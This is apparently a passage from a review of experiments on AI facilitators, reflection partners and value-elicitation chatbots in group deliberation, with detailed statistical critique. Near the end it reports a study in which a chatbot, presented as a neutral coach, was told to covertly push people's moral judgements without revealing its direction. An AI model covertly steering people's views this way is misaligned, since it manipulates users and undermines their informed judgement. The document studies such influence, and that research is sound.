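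AI can increase agreement in roles other than facilitator. Li and colleagues found that groups converged more when members had first reflected in private with an AI, but found no difference in the direction they moved. *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (2026) reports that a small proportion of AI agents, taking part as ordinary members, sped up agreement on shared conventions without changing which conventions the groups settled on. In the charity trial, the AI may instead have shifted the direction of opinion without increasing agreement.

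### One charity's share

In Study 2, the Global Fund for Women's final share was 5.5 percentage points lower with the principle-guided facilitator than with no facilitator, and 3.8 points lower with the summarising one (p < 0.001), although nobody had told the model to disfavour the charity. If all groups had counted equally in the payout, this would have cost the charity, which received $712 from that study, about $65.

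Parisi and colleagues label this analysis exploratory. They chose the study's size to detect changes in agreement and looked at individual charities afterwards. Nine charities and two facilitators give 18 comparisons, of which about one would reach the usual 5% cutoff by chance. The finding's p-value is below 0.001, so it would pass a standard correction for 18 comparisons, which lowers the cutoff to about 0.003.

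Grouping is a more serious problem. Each group discussed the Global Fund for Women in only one of its three rounds, so this comparison is between different groups, roughly 75 in each condition. The researchers used Welch's t-test, which treats every observation as independent. If they entered individual people rather than group averages, the test overstated how much information they had. Correlated answers increase the variance of an average by a factor of

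1 + (m − 1)ρ

where m is the size of the group and ρ is the correlation between its members' answers. With m = 3 and ρ close to 1, the variance almost triples and the standard error grows by a factor of about 1.7. A p-value just under 0.001 would then become about 0.06. The true p-value could be much smaller than 0.001, in which case the finding would survive this adjustment too, but the published threshold does not settle it.

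The two falls are also measured against the same 75 or so unfacilitated groups, so they are weaker confirmation of each other than they seem. If those groups happened to contain more people who liked the charity, both facilitators would appear to have lowered its share. Subtracting what people had chosen before the discussion would have removed much of this chance variation, but the analysis compares only final allocations.

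The researchers also report that Gemini raised the International Fund for Animal Welfare's share in Study 1. Study 1 had no unfacilitated groups, so the baseline must come from Study 2, and participants were not randomly assigned between the two studies. Overall, the evidence for steering is suggestive, but convincing evidence would require a new sample, with the charity and the direction of the shift specified in advance.

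### How a restated proposal could become an anchor

Parisi and colleagues looked through the transcripts and propose this explanation. Suppose a member suggests an unusual split, such as giving nothing to one of the three charities. In a group without a facilitator, this is one message among about fifteen and may go unnoticed. A facilitator that recaps the discussion repeats the figures in tidier wording, alongside the more moderate proposals. The group has then seen the unusual split twice, the second time from an apparently neutral source. It can then act as an anchor, meaning that people start from it when they choose their own split and adjust too little.

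In one conversation from Study 1, for example, a group was dividing money between two animal charities and housing for orphans, with Gemini as the facilitator. One member had chosen 40/40/20. A second had chosen 50/50/0 but said they could definitely change. The facilitator repeated both splits and asked whether there was any room for the orphans. The first member then offered to go to 50/50. The facilitator proposed 50/50/0 to the group and asked the members who had not yet answered, by name, whether they were comfortable with it. Everyone accepted, and the split that the second member had been willing to change became the group's decision in about a minute and a half.

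Even here it is hard to say what the facilitator contributed. The first member's offer came nine seconds after a facilitator message of about 100 words, so they may have been responding to the other participant rather than to the recap. All three members preferred animals from the start. The facilitator also twice invited someone to make a case for the orphans, which worked against the outcome it is supposed to have caused.

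The mechanism also doesn't fully explain the finding. Repeating outlying proposals should pull groups towards high outliers as well as low ones, so it would lower one charity's average share only if the outlying proposals about that charity were mostly low. This is plausible for the Global Fund for Women. In one of the unfacilitated conversations, a member gave it nothing because its purpose seemed too vague. But in that conversation another participant restated the proposal, by asking whether this member wanted to leave the charity out altogether, and the group settled on 20%. Since people also repeat each other's outlying proposals, the explanation holds only if facilitators do it more often or with more effect.

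The researchers also point out that the shifts were larger for charities on which unaided participants varied more. Anchoring would produce this pattern, since there are more outliers to repeat. Chance would too, because averages of widely varying numbers differ more between samples.

The printed examples from Study 2, where the fall occurred, offer little direct support. In them, the facilitators asked for reasons and named competing priorities but did not repeat anyone's percentages.

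A facilitator can also introduce figures itself. In another conversation from Study 1, GPT-5 mini proposed three splits before any participant had named a figure, and the first person to answer picked one of them. The facilitator then repeatedly averaged the members' latest positions and asked them to accept the result, until time ran out without agreement. This would be a more familiar kind of anchoring, and an organiser could prevent much of it by instructing the facilitator not to suggest figures. To test the subtler effect of repeating participants' own figures, researchers could randomly assign groups to a facilitator that may repeat those figures or to one that may refer only to participants' reasons.

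### Feeling included and taking part

At the end of Study 2, significantly more participants preferred a round with a facilitator than would be expected from an even split. People who cared more about the allocations were less likely to prefer talking without one (r = −0.32). If the steering is real, the people who cared more about the allocations also tended to prefer the facilitation that changed them.

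Many participants explained their preference by saying that the facilitator had made sure everyone was heard. Parisi and colleagues counted 90 such explanations for the summarising facilitator and 106 for the principle-guided one, making inclusion the most common reason overall. But participants cited structure most often for the summarising facilitator (141) and useful questions most often for the principle-guided one (134).

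The transcripts show no matching change in who spoke. The researchers measured inequality as the variance in the number of messages sent by the three members, which was 2.22 without a facilitator, 2.39 with the summariser and 2.14 with the principle-guided facilitator. These differences are within the range of chance. About once per discussion, or 251 times in total, the principle-guided facilitator had identified uneven participation and chosen to invite a quiet member to speak. The three members together sent slightly fewer messages when a facilitator was present, 14 instead of 15.

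The paper calls this an illusion of inclusion. That label is a little strong, because straight after each round people rated how far they had felt heard at 4.5 out of 5 without a facilitator and 4.4 with either one. The sense of inclusion appears only later, when people explain why they preferred one round to another. "It included everyone" is then a natural reason to give for preferring a facilitator, and it can sincerely describe what the facilitator's messages were meant to do. Counting messages is also a crude measure, since a member's influence can change even if they speak as often as before.

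*Bringing Everyone to the Table* (Alsobay, Rothschild and colleagues, 2026), an experiment on another kind of decision, found nearly the opposite. Each of 281 groups of five got no help, a one-time reminder to share information, a human facilitator or GPT-4o as facilitator. Every member contributed at least one new fact in 61% of the groups with the AI, compared with 39% of the groups with no help. One reason may be that 68% of the AI's messages addressed a member directly, compared with only 25% of the human facilitators' messages. Yet participants rated how well they had been able to contribute about the same in every condition. Some liked being prompted, while one said it had singled them out.

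The two studies suggest that satisfaction surveys are not a reliable way to check whether a facilitator has made a discussion more equal, because people praised inclusion when participation had not changed and did not give higher ratings when it had.

### When the group has a right answer to find

Alsobay and colleagues gave groups a hidden profile task, in which they chose a city to host a sporting event. Each member had only some of the facts, and these made the same inferior city look best to everyone. The best city became clear only when the group pools its facts. Groups with the AI facilitator mentioned about three more of the 30 facts than groups with no help (d = 0.61), but they did not make better decisions. The best city was chosen by 23% of groups with the AI and 31% of groups without help, a difference that chance could easily explain.

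Sharing more information was not enough because people did not act on what they heard. If the AI-facilitated groups had counted the advantages and disadvantages that came up, 63% of them would have chosen the best city. The researchers think first impressions may have kept members attached to the city they favoured at the start.

A newer trial, *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (Córdova, Chiang and colleagues, 2026), had a different result. In it, 138 groups of three had to pick the best of three job candidates. The facilitator, GPT-5, did not know the candidates' ratings. Whenever someone posted a message, the system scored how useful it would be to summarise, to prompt a quiet member or to argue for an alternative, and it intervened only when the highest score was above 70 out of 100. All three members chose the right candidate in 32.6% of groups without a facilitator and 56.5%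 with one.

The newer model may explain the improvement, but so may the facilitator's different timing, its arguments against early agreement, or the smaller groups. The task was probably easier as well, because each member's information pointed to a different candidate, so the members did not start out favouring the same wrong one. No comparison separates these explanations. In addition, a group counted as correct only if its vote was unanimous, and facilitated groups had more than four times the odds of voting unanimously. Some of the improvement could therefore come from persuading one dissenter to join two members who had already chosen correctly.

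This trial is relevant to stated values even though its task was factual. The facilitator had no information that would favour one candidate, yet its messages changed what many groups decided. When a group has a right answer to find, researchers can show that such a change was an improvement. If the group were instead dividing money between women's rights and clean oceans, researchers could not tell from a shift of the same size alone whether the facilitator had helped the group think or had pushed it. Córdova and colleagues leave open whether this kind of facilitation helps when no correct answer exists.

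### Common ground, missing viewpoints and seniority

Telling an AI facilitator to look for agreement may favour whichever side a group already leans towards. In *Consensus or Diversity?*, Xia, Wang and colleagues compared two AI facilitators, both running on DeepSeek-V4. The first summarised the discussion and proposed common ground. The second used profiles built from a Dutch survey of over 12,000 people to identify which viewpoint was missing, then presented arguments from that viewpoint. Groups of four discussed one climate policy with each facilitator. The two policies were compulsory energy improvements for homeowners and more offshore wind power.

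With the common-ground design, two of the four groups moved further in the direction they had leaned at the start, most clearly a group in which three of the four members had opposed the policy. One would expect this shift if a summary reflects what people have said, since most of what people say in a lopsided group supports one side. With the missing-viewpoint design, most groups became more moderate.

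However, the experiment had only 16 participants, all from one master's course, and the authors call their findings descriptive. With so few groups, it is hard to separate the effect of the design from that of the topic, and no group talked without an AI. The missing-viewpoint design also isn't neutral, because it is built to argue against the group's lean and so push the group towards the middle. An organiser who thinks that a group has good reasons for its lean might not want that.

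When one side also has more power, adding dissenting arguments may not be enough to change a decision. Lee and Lee (2026), in *Rethinking AI-Mediated Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making*, report an experiment with 96 Korean participants in 24 groups, each with three "seniors" and one "junior". The researchers assigned these roles at random, according to *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (2026). Some groups had no AI, while in others an AI posted counterarguments to the emerging majority view. In a third condition, the AI also paraphrased the junior's private messages and posted them as its own, so that nobody could tell which points came from a person.

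The final decision matched the seniors' preference in 80% of cases across the conditions, but the AI changed how juniors felt about the process. When it only offered counterarguments, juniors were more satisfied and felt less marginalised, in line with the team's earlier study of 48 people, *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (2025). When it relayed juniors' messages, they participated more but were less satisfied and less comfortable speaking up. Seniors discounted the relayed points because they thought they came from the AI, so juniors watched the group ignore their ideas.

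The 80% figure is weaker evidence about the effect of rank than it might seem, because three people usually outvote one whatever their titles. Each group made two decisions, so if the conditions were equal in size, each had only about 16 decisions. With so few, a moderate effect on the outcome could easily have gone unnoticed.

### Changing the model and changing the instructions

Live trials clearly show that the choice of model and the choice of prompt both affect how a facilitator behaves, but they give much weaker evidence that either determines the outcome of a group's discussion. In the charity trial, under the same minimal prompt, Claude sent an average of 2 messages per discussion and Gemini sent 6. Gemini wrote 539 words per discussion, more than four times as many as the three people combined. With the more specific prompts of Study 2, the same Gemini model wrote only 186 words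 as a summariser and 120 as the principle-guided facilitator. An organiser who writes a vague prompt therefore leaves much of the facilitator's design to the model's developer.

The endpoints differed much less. Agreement rose by 10.6 points less with GPT-5 mini than with Claude, but an approximate 95% interval for this gap runs from about −1 to 22, so the models could have been equally effective or very different. In Study 2, the two prompts lowered the Global Fund for Women's share by 5.5 and 3.8 points. If those falls are real, the difference between the prompts explains at most a small part of them, and the rest came from something both facilitators shared, such as the model or the mere presence of a facilitator. The study used only one model, so we can't tell from it whether Claude or GPT-5 mini would have lowered the same charity's share.

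*Learning to GUIDE the Group* (Liu, Kuo and colleagues, 2026), a later and larger study that shares two researchers with the charity trial, compared different instructions for the same facilitator model. Each group of three discussed a policy, negotiated over money and tried to agree on a charity. The researchers first ran 144 groups with handwritten facilitation prompts. They then had a model study those conversations and compile 53 rules, which they used with 154 new groups. Several of the rules recommend asking a question over offering a numerical template that might anchor the group.

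With the learned rules, the facilitator wrote 29% fewer words and participants reported less friction. Unanimous agreement on a charity fell from 88.2% to 83.8%. This change was not significant, but the data are also consistent with a drop of 12 points. In the policy discussions, where the model was instructed to remain neutral, people moved towards the proposal under discussion by an average of 0.15 on a five-point scale in both sets of groups. Rewriting the instructions therefore seems to have had little effect on the direction in which opinions moved. But Liu and colleagues did not assign people to the two sets at random, and without any unfacilitated groups, it is unclear whether the facilitator caused the shift.

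*Technology-Supported Moderation in Online Deliberation* (Gelauff, Goel and Sakshuwong, 2026) describes a trial in Finland whose organisers randomly assigned people to meet in person with a human moderator, by video with a human moderator, or on a platform with automated moderation and no human moderator. Opinions shifted by similar amounts in all three. The platform manages the agenda and the speaking queue and nudges quiet participants, but it avoids giving the group a moderator with a voice of its own. The finding suggests that replacing a restrained human moderator with a restrained automated one makes little difference to opinions. The trial did not test a facilitator that summarises, proposes splits or argues.

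A further Finnish experiment, from spring 2026, should help separate these functions. *How AI Affects Deliberative Processes and Their Outcomes?* (Jäske, Kulha and colleagues) describes a trial in which about 400 university students discussed the use of AI in higher education. The researchers separately varied whether AI helped participants learn about the topic and whether it helped integrate their viewpoints, and they surveyed attitudes before and after. The abstract reports no results. The project's final report, *Artificial Intelligence in University Studies* (Kulha, Leino and colleagues, 2026), presents the students' recommendations, including that courses should keep some tasks free of AI.

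## Trials in which AI guides private reflection without taking a side

An organiser who worries about steering can forbid the AI to recommend anything. Two randomised experiments from autumn 2026 tested AI with this restriction on people reflecting alone. Rahman and colleagues measured value priorities, and Li and colleagues measured positions on policies before and after a group discussion. In both experiments, talking with the AI changed people's answers more than the comparison task did, but the difference had mostly disappeared by the final measurement, for different reasons in each.

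### Advice on other people's dilemmas

In Rahman and colleagues' experiment, 200 adults in the United States gave advice on three real dilemmas from Reddit in which the writer's own plans conflicted with ties to other people. In one, someone could take a better-paid job in another city or stay in the city they and their partner liked. In another, an 18-year-old with a sports scholarship wanted to become a personal trainer, but his stepfather wanted him to study law for the family's reputation. In the third, a 23-year-old who did most of the caring for a younger sibling with a learning disability had signed a lease two hours away.

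For each dilemma, participants read the post, wrote at least 30 words of advice and then filled in a questionnaire about their own values. All three rounds took place in one session of about half an hour, and the order of the dilemmas varied. AI was involved only in the second round, when 150 people discussed the dilemma for up to ten minutes with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini (50 people each) before writing their advice. The prompt described the model as a thinking partner and barred it from recommending an action, promoting a value or settling the question. Every conversation opened with the same message asking what was worth weighing, which kept people from starting with a leaning that the model might then have agreed with.

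The other 50 people read a fixed text of about 350 words, on the same screen and under the same "thinking partner" label. The researchers had merged the three models' answers into this text and included only considerations already in the post. The live conversations were unscripted and could bring in other considerations, so the conditions differed in content as well as in whether people could reply.

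### How the personal-minus-social score works

Schwartz's theory distinguishes 19 basic values and arranges them in a circle, so that neighbouring values fit together and opposite ones conflict. They fall into four broad groups:

- Openness to change (OC) covers independence, novelty and pleasure.
- Self-enhancement (SE) covers achievement and power.
- Conservation (CO) covers security, tradition and conformity.
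- Self-transcendence (ST) covers care for other people and for nature.

The first two groups concern a person's own interests and make up personal focus. The other two concern relations with others and make up social focus.

The full questionnaire has 57 portraits, three for each value, in sentences such as "It is important to them to be wealthy". To avoid showing anyone the same portrait twice, Rahman and colleagues split it into three forms of 19 and used one in each round. In a preliminary study of 100 people, scores from each short form correlated between 0.88 and 0.97 with scores from the full questionnaire. The main outcome was the difference between the two kinds of focus:

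score = (4 × OC + 3 × SE) / 7 − (5 × CO + 5 × ST) / 10

Each abbreviation stands for a person's average rating of that group, and each weight is the number of portraits in the group. A positive score means the person rated personal values higher than social values on average. Someone who averages 4.5 on openness to change, 3.5 on self-enhancement, 4 on conservation and 5 on self-transcendence has a personal average of 4.07 and a social average of 4.5, so the score is −0.43. If the same person rated the three self-enhancement portraits one point higher and changed nothing else, the score would rise to 0.

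Subtracting a person's average rating does not change this score, because the same amount comes off both halves. The adjustment therefore did not distort the main result, although it did distort the separate figure for concern for others.

### A shift towards personal focus

All four groups began on the social side, with average scores between −0.29 and −0.47. After the conversations, the averages of all three AI groups were above zero. Scores rose by 0.43 points more with ChatGPT, 0.38 more with Claude and 0.31 more with Gemini than among people who read the fixed text (d = 0.51, 0.46 and 0.37). All three differences remained significant after correction for multiple tests.

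The ChatGPT figure is as large as the change in the example above, where one person rates three of the 17 relevant portraits one point higher. Most of the shift came from self-enhancement. People described themselves as caring more about achievement and power, but hardly less about other people. The change is modest, but the AI was not trying to change people's value priorities. Rahman and colleagues point to a review of 25 experiments in which researchers did try to do so, and those effects were also small to medium.

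To compare the three models, the researchers expressed each group's average change as a direction on Schwartz's circle. The directions were within about 10 degrees of each other, although each was uncertain by roughly 20 degrees either way. The researchers suggest that all three models lean towards the values of Western, educated and wealthy societies, as earlier studies have found in the text that models produce.

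That may be right, but the experiment did not test it, because the researchers did not score which considerations the models emphasized. The task itself could also have moved participants in a common direction. Each dilemma put the advice seeker's own plans at stake, so spending a few more minutes on that person's situation might draw attention to personal goals, whoever the conversation partner is. Comparing the models with a human thinking partner given the same instructions would help separate these explanations.

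### How quickly the shift faded

In the third round, people advised on a new dilemma without AI. By then, the AI groups had changed since the start by nearly the same amount as the control group, with differences of only −0.06 to +0.08 points. The round took about six minutes, so the earlier difference disappeared quickly.

The gap between the AI groups and the control group disappeared partly because the control group had moved too. Between the second and third rounds, the AI groups' scores fell by 0.20 to 0.27 points while the control group's rose by 0.11. The AI groups still kept more than half of their shift around the circle, measured from their own starting point. Advising on these dilemmas seems to have moved everyone towards personal focus, and talking with the AI moved people sooner and, for a short time, further.

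The estimates are also imprecise. The smallest reliably detectable gap implies a standard error of about 0.13 points per comparison, so the 95% interval around the highest third-round estimate extends up to about a third of a point. Most of the effect faded, but the data do not rule out a smaller lasting one.

The new dilemma may also have displaced the considerations that came up in the conversation. If so, the shift might last longer in people who keep thinking about the same problem, as those who ask a chatbot about a decision of their own usually do. Rahman and colleagues add that the values active at the moment of a judgement best predict the choice, so a short-lived shift can matter if the person decides before it fades. Teng and colleagues found changes in moral judgement that lasted two weeks, but their chatbot argued for a side.

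### What users' ratings and advice revealed

After the second round, participants rated the AI on seven measures, including trust, likeability, intelligence and the quality of its responses. They rated all three models favourably, but the ratings did not predict who had shifted, so an organiser may not be able to rely on users to notice an AI's influence. Together the seven measures explained 7.5% of the variation in people's shifts (p = 0.131), and seven unrelated measures would explain nearly 5% by chance in a sample of 150. People who had only read the fixed text rated it about as highly as the others rated their conversations.

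People's written advice shared more words and meaning with the messages they had received than with messages the same model had sent someone else about the same dilemma. However, the values of people who borrowed more did not shift more, so borrowed wording does not seem to explain the change in values.

The advice shifted in one direction but did not become more alike across participants, at least at first. By the third round, people in the AI groups had become more similar in how sharply they distinguished between the values they rated high and low, but not in which values they put first.

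### Reflection before a group discussion

Li and colleagues wanted to know whether private reflection with an AI improves the discussion that follows, and they recorded people's positions along the way. Each of their 1,173 participants considered one of three American policies:

- ending federal funding for public broadcasters
- requiring people on Medicaid, the public health insurance for people with low incomes, to work, study or do community service
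- letting police use live facial recognition in public places

Participants read a short neutral briefing and rated their agreement with the policy from 1 to 7. They then spent seven minutes talking with an AI that asked them questions, answering the same kinds of question in writing, or watching an irrelevant video, and rated the policy again. Finally, they discussed the policy by text for ten minutes in groups of three, with no AI present, and rated it a third time. Everyone in a group had done the same task before the discussion. In 303 of the 391 groups, the members started with opposing positions.

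The AI was Google's open model Gemma 4. Its prompt prohibited it from praising or criticising anyone's view or trying to make people less extreme. But the prompt also included the person's starting rating and allowed the AI to raise a competing consideration.

In one exchange about the Medicaid rule, the AI recommended nothing but raised a point that counts against the policy. A participant who mildly supported the rule, rating it 5, thought that people who want help from the government should contribute to society, and later remarked that wealth comes from health. The AI asked how that remark fitted with the principle, since people may need to be healthy to work. The participant replied that the question seemed circular. In the discussion, they said that the rule might unfairly hurt people with health problems, and their final rating was 4. However, their rating changed only during the discussion,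 and the rating of a comparable participant who had reflected in writing fell further, from 5 to 3.

| | Questioning AI | Written reflection | Irrelevant video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed their rating before the discussion | 30.1% | 23.0% | 17.4% |
| Switched between for, neutral and against before the discussion | 13.8% | 7.4% | 6.4% |
| Average movement before the discussion, in points | 0.42 | 0.30 | 0.24 |
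| Average movement from start to finish, in points | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.79 |
| Change during the discussion in the gap between the furthest-apart members | −0.56 | −0.45 | −0.37 |

The video group shows how often people change their rating simply because someone asks them again. The share of people who changed their rating was about 13 percentage points higher after talking with the AI than in the video group, and about 6 points higher after reflecting in writing. Some of the extra change may come from new facts. When people asked the AI a factual question, it told them to look up the answer, and people in the AI group were more likely to report searching for information.

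During the discussion the order reversed, with the video group moving 0.70 points on average and the AI group 0.55. By the end, all three groups had moved almost equally far. Li and colleagues conclude that the AI brought forward changes that would otherwise have happened in the discussion. They suggest that people in the AI group had already rehearsed part of the argument in their heads.

Opinions narrowed most in the groups that had reflected with the AI, but the evidence for this difference is weaker than the order in the table suggests. The p-value for narrowing in the video groups, 0.008, implies a standard error of about 0.14 points. If the AI groups' figure was about as precise, the 95% interval for the extra 0.19 points of narrowing runs from about −0.2 to 0.6, which includes zero. Narrowing was also measured from after the private reflection, so if reflection had pushed a group's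 members apart, they would have had more disagreement to narrow.

In the 88 groups whose members had not started with opposing positions, people became more extreme during discussion, by 0.24 points after AI reflection, 0.35 after writing and 0.36 after the video. The differences between these increases were not significant.

### Whether equal movement rules out steering

The totals measure how far people moved but not in which direction, so their near equality cannot support Li and colleagues' inference that the AI does not systematically steer people. Suppose half of the video group moved up by 0.75 points and half moved down by 0.75, while everyone in the AI group moved down by 0.75. Average movement would be 0.75 points in both groups, but the AI group would have shifted towards opposing the policy, while the video group's average position would not have changed.

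Their finding about direction is more relevant. On average, people moved against facial recognition (by 0.34 points) and against the Medicaid requirement (by 0.33), and hardly moved on broadcasting. The direction of change did not differ between conditions, which counts against strong steering. But each policy had only about 130 people in each condition. If individual changes had a standard deviation of 1.2 points, which is a guess, the 95% interval for the difference between two conditions on one policy would extend about 0.3 points either way, or more after allowing for the grouping. The study could therefore have missed steering almost as large as the average shift on facial recognition.

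The discussion might also have hidden an earlier push from the AI, because the two other members could have pulled a person back. The AI's direct influence should be clearest in the rating people gave just before they met their group, but the published averages for that stage again give only the distance people moved, without the direction. Some people did move back, since average movement in the AI group was 0.42 points before the discussion and 0.55 during it, a total of 0.97, yet people finished only 0.73 points from where they had begun. Part of this gap is probably noise, because the video group's figures also add up to more than its overall change (0.94 compared with 0.79).

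Li and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix that even a carefully designed neutral AI could unintentionally steer opinion. Reporting the average change in each direction for each policy at each stage would test for this better than reporting the totals.

### How the two results fit together

Of the two experiments, only Rahman and colleagues' supports the conclusion that a non-directive AI has a real but brief effect, because their participants' scores began to fall back once the AI was gone. In Li and colleagues' experiment, the difference between conditions disappeared because participants who had watched a video caught up after a discussion with two other people who had views of their own. The experiment cannot show whether the early difference would have lasted without that discussion.

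The outcomes also differ. Value priorities and policy positions can shift separately, so a change in value priorities is consistent with no steering on policy positions.

The control conditions also differ. Rahman and colleagues' control group read the main considerations, whereas the video group had nothing relevant to think about. The written reflection group is the closer match to Rahman and colleagues' control group. Compared with written reflection, the AI increased the share of people who changed their rating by 7 percentage points.

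Neither experiment varied the instructions, which leaves open how much another set of equally neutral questions would have changed the result.

### Interviews that turn answers into value statements

A reflective conversation can also end with the AI writing down what the person values. Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, tried this with a representative sample of 500 Americans. They wanted values that could guide the training of language models, so their chatbot asked people what mattered in responding to three deliberately divisive requests, including one for advice about abortion.

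Their method, moral graph elicitation, defines a value narrowly as something that a person pays attention to when choosing and cares about for its own sake. Someone choosing a restaurant for a reunion with a close friend might check that it is open and that it allows an intimate conversation, but only the intimacy reflects a value. The chatbot asks what people attend to, leaves out the practical points and writes up the rest as a "values card" with a title, a summary and a short list. If someone offers a slogan such as "Abortion is Murder", the chatbot asks about meaningful choices they have made.

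Participants then compare pairs of cards and judge which value is wiser in a particular situation. Value A is wiser than value B for a person if, after learning to choose by A, they would no longer need B, perhaps because A captures what was important about B. These judgements link the cards into a graph, and the values people judged wisest can guide a model's answers in that situation.

In the trial, 89.1% of participants felt well represented, and 89% thought the final graph was fair even if other people had not judged their value the wisest. Participants also said they left with a better idea of what was important to them.

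That last finding reflects well on the interview, but it makes the cards harder to interpret. If people were unsure beforehand, a card may record a value that the interview helped to form. The chatbot's instructions also limit what the card can contain. For the abortion question, the paper contrasts the rule of following a religious leader with a participant's criterion of whether one can help the person find people with more wisdom and life experience. Someone who sincerely cares about the rule itself might agree with the criterion and still feel that it leaves out the main point.

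Klingefjord and colleagues need not regard this as a flaw, because they think people's values improve as they better understand what matters to them, and they want a method that captures this learning. On that view, a value formed during the interview can be a better guide than what the person would have said beforehand. This is a problem only if someone presents the cards as a record of what people already valued.

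The influence is easier to see in a system described in *Democratizing Reward Design for Personal and Representative Value-Alignment* (Blair, Larson and Law, 2024). Users watch a software agent gather apples in a simple game and explain whether it is behaving respectfully. A language model then guesses what they are basing their judgements on and suggests other things to consider. If a user seems to care whether the agent stays in its own orchard, the model might mention picking up rubbish or stealing apples. Users can then revise their earlier judgements. Someone who had never connected rubbish with respect may do so from then on, and will probably recognise the resulting definition as their own. Blair and colleagues designed it this way because users may not know beforehand exactly what they mean by a value such as respect.

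### AI-made profiles and their opposites

A stricter test of a profile is whether people prefer it to a wrong one. In *AI and My Values*, Yun, Su and Wang (2026) had 20 people in their twenties chat with a friendly bot for about a month. Participants sent an average of 159 messages about their daily lives, and the bot's prompt did not mention values. An AI then predicted how each person would answer five questions. Two were the same for everyone, one about wealth and one about community and individual freedom. Each participant chose the other three, which were personal, such as what love means to them.

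For each question, participants rated four answers from 1 (not like me at all) to 6 (very much like me), without knowing where the answers came from.

| What the AI worked from | Wealth | Community or freedom | Personal questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| The person's chats | 4.80 | 4.95 | 4.83 |
| The person's Schwartz questionnaire | 4.85 | 4.50 | 4.62 |
| Random values | 3.55 | 3.35 | 3.70 |
| Deliberately opposite values | 2.85 | 3.10 | 2.27 |

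The gap between the chat-based and opposite answers is large, but participants usually spotted the opposite answers, so the random answers are a better benchmark. The random answers contained no information about the person and still scored close to the midpoint of 3.5, partly because they were pleasant and general enough to suit many people. The chat-based answers scored 1.1 to 1.6 points higher, which suggests that the AI had learned something about the person. Some of that advantage may have come from style, since the chat-based answers also imitated the person's writing and the rating did not separate style from content.

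The AI also filled in the Schwartz questionnaire on each person's behalf. In a blind comparison of the resulting charts, 15 of the 20 participants preferred the one based on their own answers, and 5 preferred the AI's. The AI's ratings were within one point of the person's own 63.6% of the time. Two random ratings from 1 to 6 would be that close 44% of the time, so the agreement is above chance but moderate.

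Participants then read the AI's reasons for each rating, written in the first person as if by the participant. One man had given a 5 to the statement that it was important for his country to be secure and stable. The AI had given it a 2. Its reason was that he didn't think about this, although the subject had never come up in their chats. After reading this, he agreed with the AI, saying, "I just don't think about it." Another participant had rated caring for nature at 5 but came to see the AI's 2 as fair because she did little about it.

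Some participants resisted the AI's reading of them. One laughed at an explanation that inferred a lack of interest in wealth from a cheap kebab, and another agreed that a message sounded like him but denied that he wanted power over people. In some cases the AI's reading may have been the better one. Several participants realised from the explanations that they had misunderstood questions in the original survey, and one thought that her habit of choosing middle answers had hidden her real opinions.

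### Why endorsing a profile does not show a prior value

Someone who endorses a profile may be recognising a value they already held, agreeing with a description that would suit almost anyone, or endorsing a value they came to hold while discussing it or reading the AI's explanation. They would give the same answer in each case, and they may be unable to tell which has happened.

Because Yun and colleagues measured people's views beforehand, they can show that the man who changed his mind about national security had answered differently before he read the AI's reasons. The comparison does not show which answer was right. His first answer may have been careless, or it may have been a sincere priority that a fluent explanation led him to abandon. When a values card is first written during an interview, there is no earlier version to compare it with.

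If someone had used Rahman and colleagues' chatbots to draw up value profiles, a questionnaire taken straight after the conversation would have shown 0.3 to 0.4 points more personal focus than one taken after reading the fixed text. A few minutes later, there would have been hardly any difference. The researchers recommend measuring values before the conversation, by a separate method, or again after a delay.

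These precautions would catch temporary shifts, but they would not distinguish a value that a person discovers in conversation from one that the conversation creates, since both could be missing from the first measurement and present in the last. Researchers could learn more by randomly assigning people to interviewers that ask different follow-up questions. One chatbot might ask participants about a time they stood up for themselves, and another about a time they gave something up for someone else. If 89% of people in both groups felt well represented, but one group's cards were mostly about independence and the other's mostly about loyalty, their approval would not show that either interview had found values people held beforehand.

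## Trials in which AI argues for an assigned side

Researchers can test an AI mediator's influence most directly by telling it to argue one side to one group and the opposite side to another. If the AI argues for a higher minimum wage to everyone and people come to favour one, the AI may have steered them, or the arguments may be good ones that would have persuaded anybody who heard them.

Suppose people start at an average position b, and spending ten minutes on the topic shifts them by c whatever the AI says. An AI that argues for a proposal raises support by a further p, and one that argues against it lowers support by q:

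endpoint with an AI in favour = b + c + p

endpoint with an AI against = b + c − q

gap between the endpoints = p + q

Comparing the two groups' final views cancels out the effects of where people started and of thinking about the topic. If final views depended only on starting views and the merits of the question, the gap between the groups would be zero. A large gap means that the organiser's choice of side changed the result. It doesn't necessarily mean that anyone was deceived, since each group may have heard true arguments for only one side.

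This reasoning requires that participants be randomly assigned to hear one side or the other. Teng and colleagues pushed people in both directions, but they did not assign the sides at random.

### Stricter and more lenient moral judgements

Teng and colleagues recruited 53 young adults at the University of Hong Kong. In each of eight rounds, participants read about an act, such as a teacher hitting a student's hand with a ruler because the student fell asleep in class. They rated how immoral it was, talked with a chatbot for five minutes and rated it again. In four rounds the chatbot discussed the act and tried to shift the rating. In the other four it made small talk, for example about whether the participant preferred cats or dogs.

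The persuasive chatbot's prompt described it as a neutral coach and instructed it never to state which way it was trying to move the judgement. To make a judgement stricter, it was to raise matters such as foreseeable harm and irreversible consequences. To make one more lenient, it was to ask about motives, situational pressure and whether the damage could be repaired.

| | First rating | After the conversation | Two weeks later |
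|---|---|---|---|
| Pushed towards strictness (26 people) | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
| Pushed towards leniency (47 people) | 7.48 | 6.98 | 6.81 |
| Small talk (47 people) | 5.58 | 5.55 | 5.38 |

Both shifts were significant and were still present after two weeks. Participants found the two chatbots about equally likeable and convincing, and the researchers conclude that people were not aware of the influence. The ratings don't establish this, because someone can notice that a chatbot is arguing for leniency and still like it as much as one that asks about pets.

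### Regression to the mean

The chatbot pushed high raters down and low raters up, the direction in which extreme ratings drift anyway. Statisticians call this drift regression to the mean. A rating reflects a fairly stable opinion plus passing influences, such as mood or a careless reading of the question. When someone gives an unusually low rating, those influences probably pushed it down, and they are unlikely to do so again next time. On average,

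expected second rating = m + r(x − m)

where x is the first rating, m is the average rating and r is the correlation between ratings on the two occasions. If m is 6 and r is 0.8, people who first answered 3 will answer 3.6 on average the second time, and people who first answered 8 will answer 7.6.

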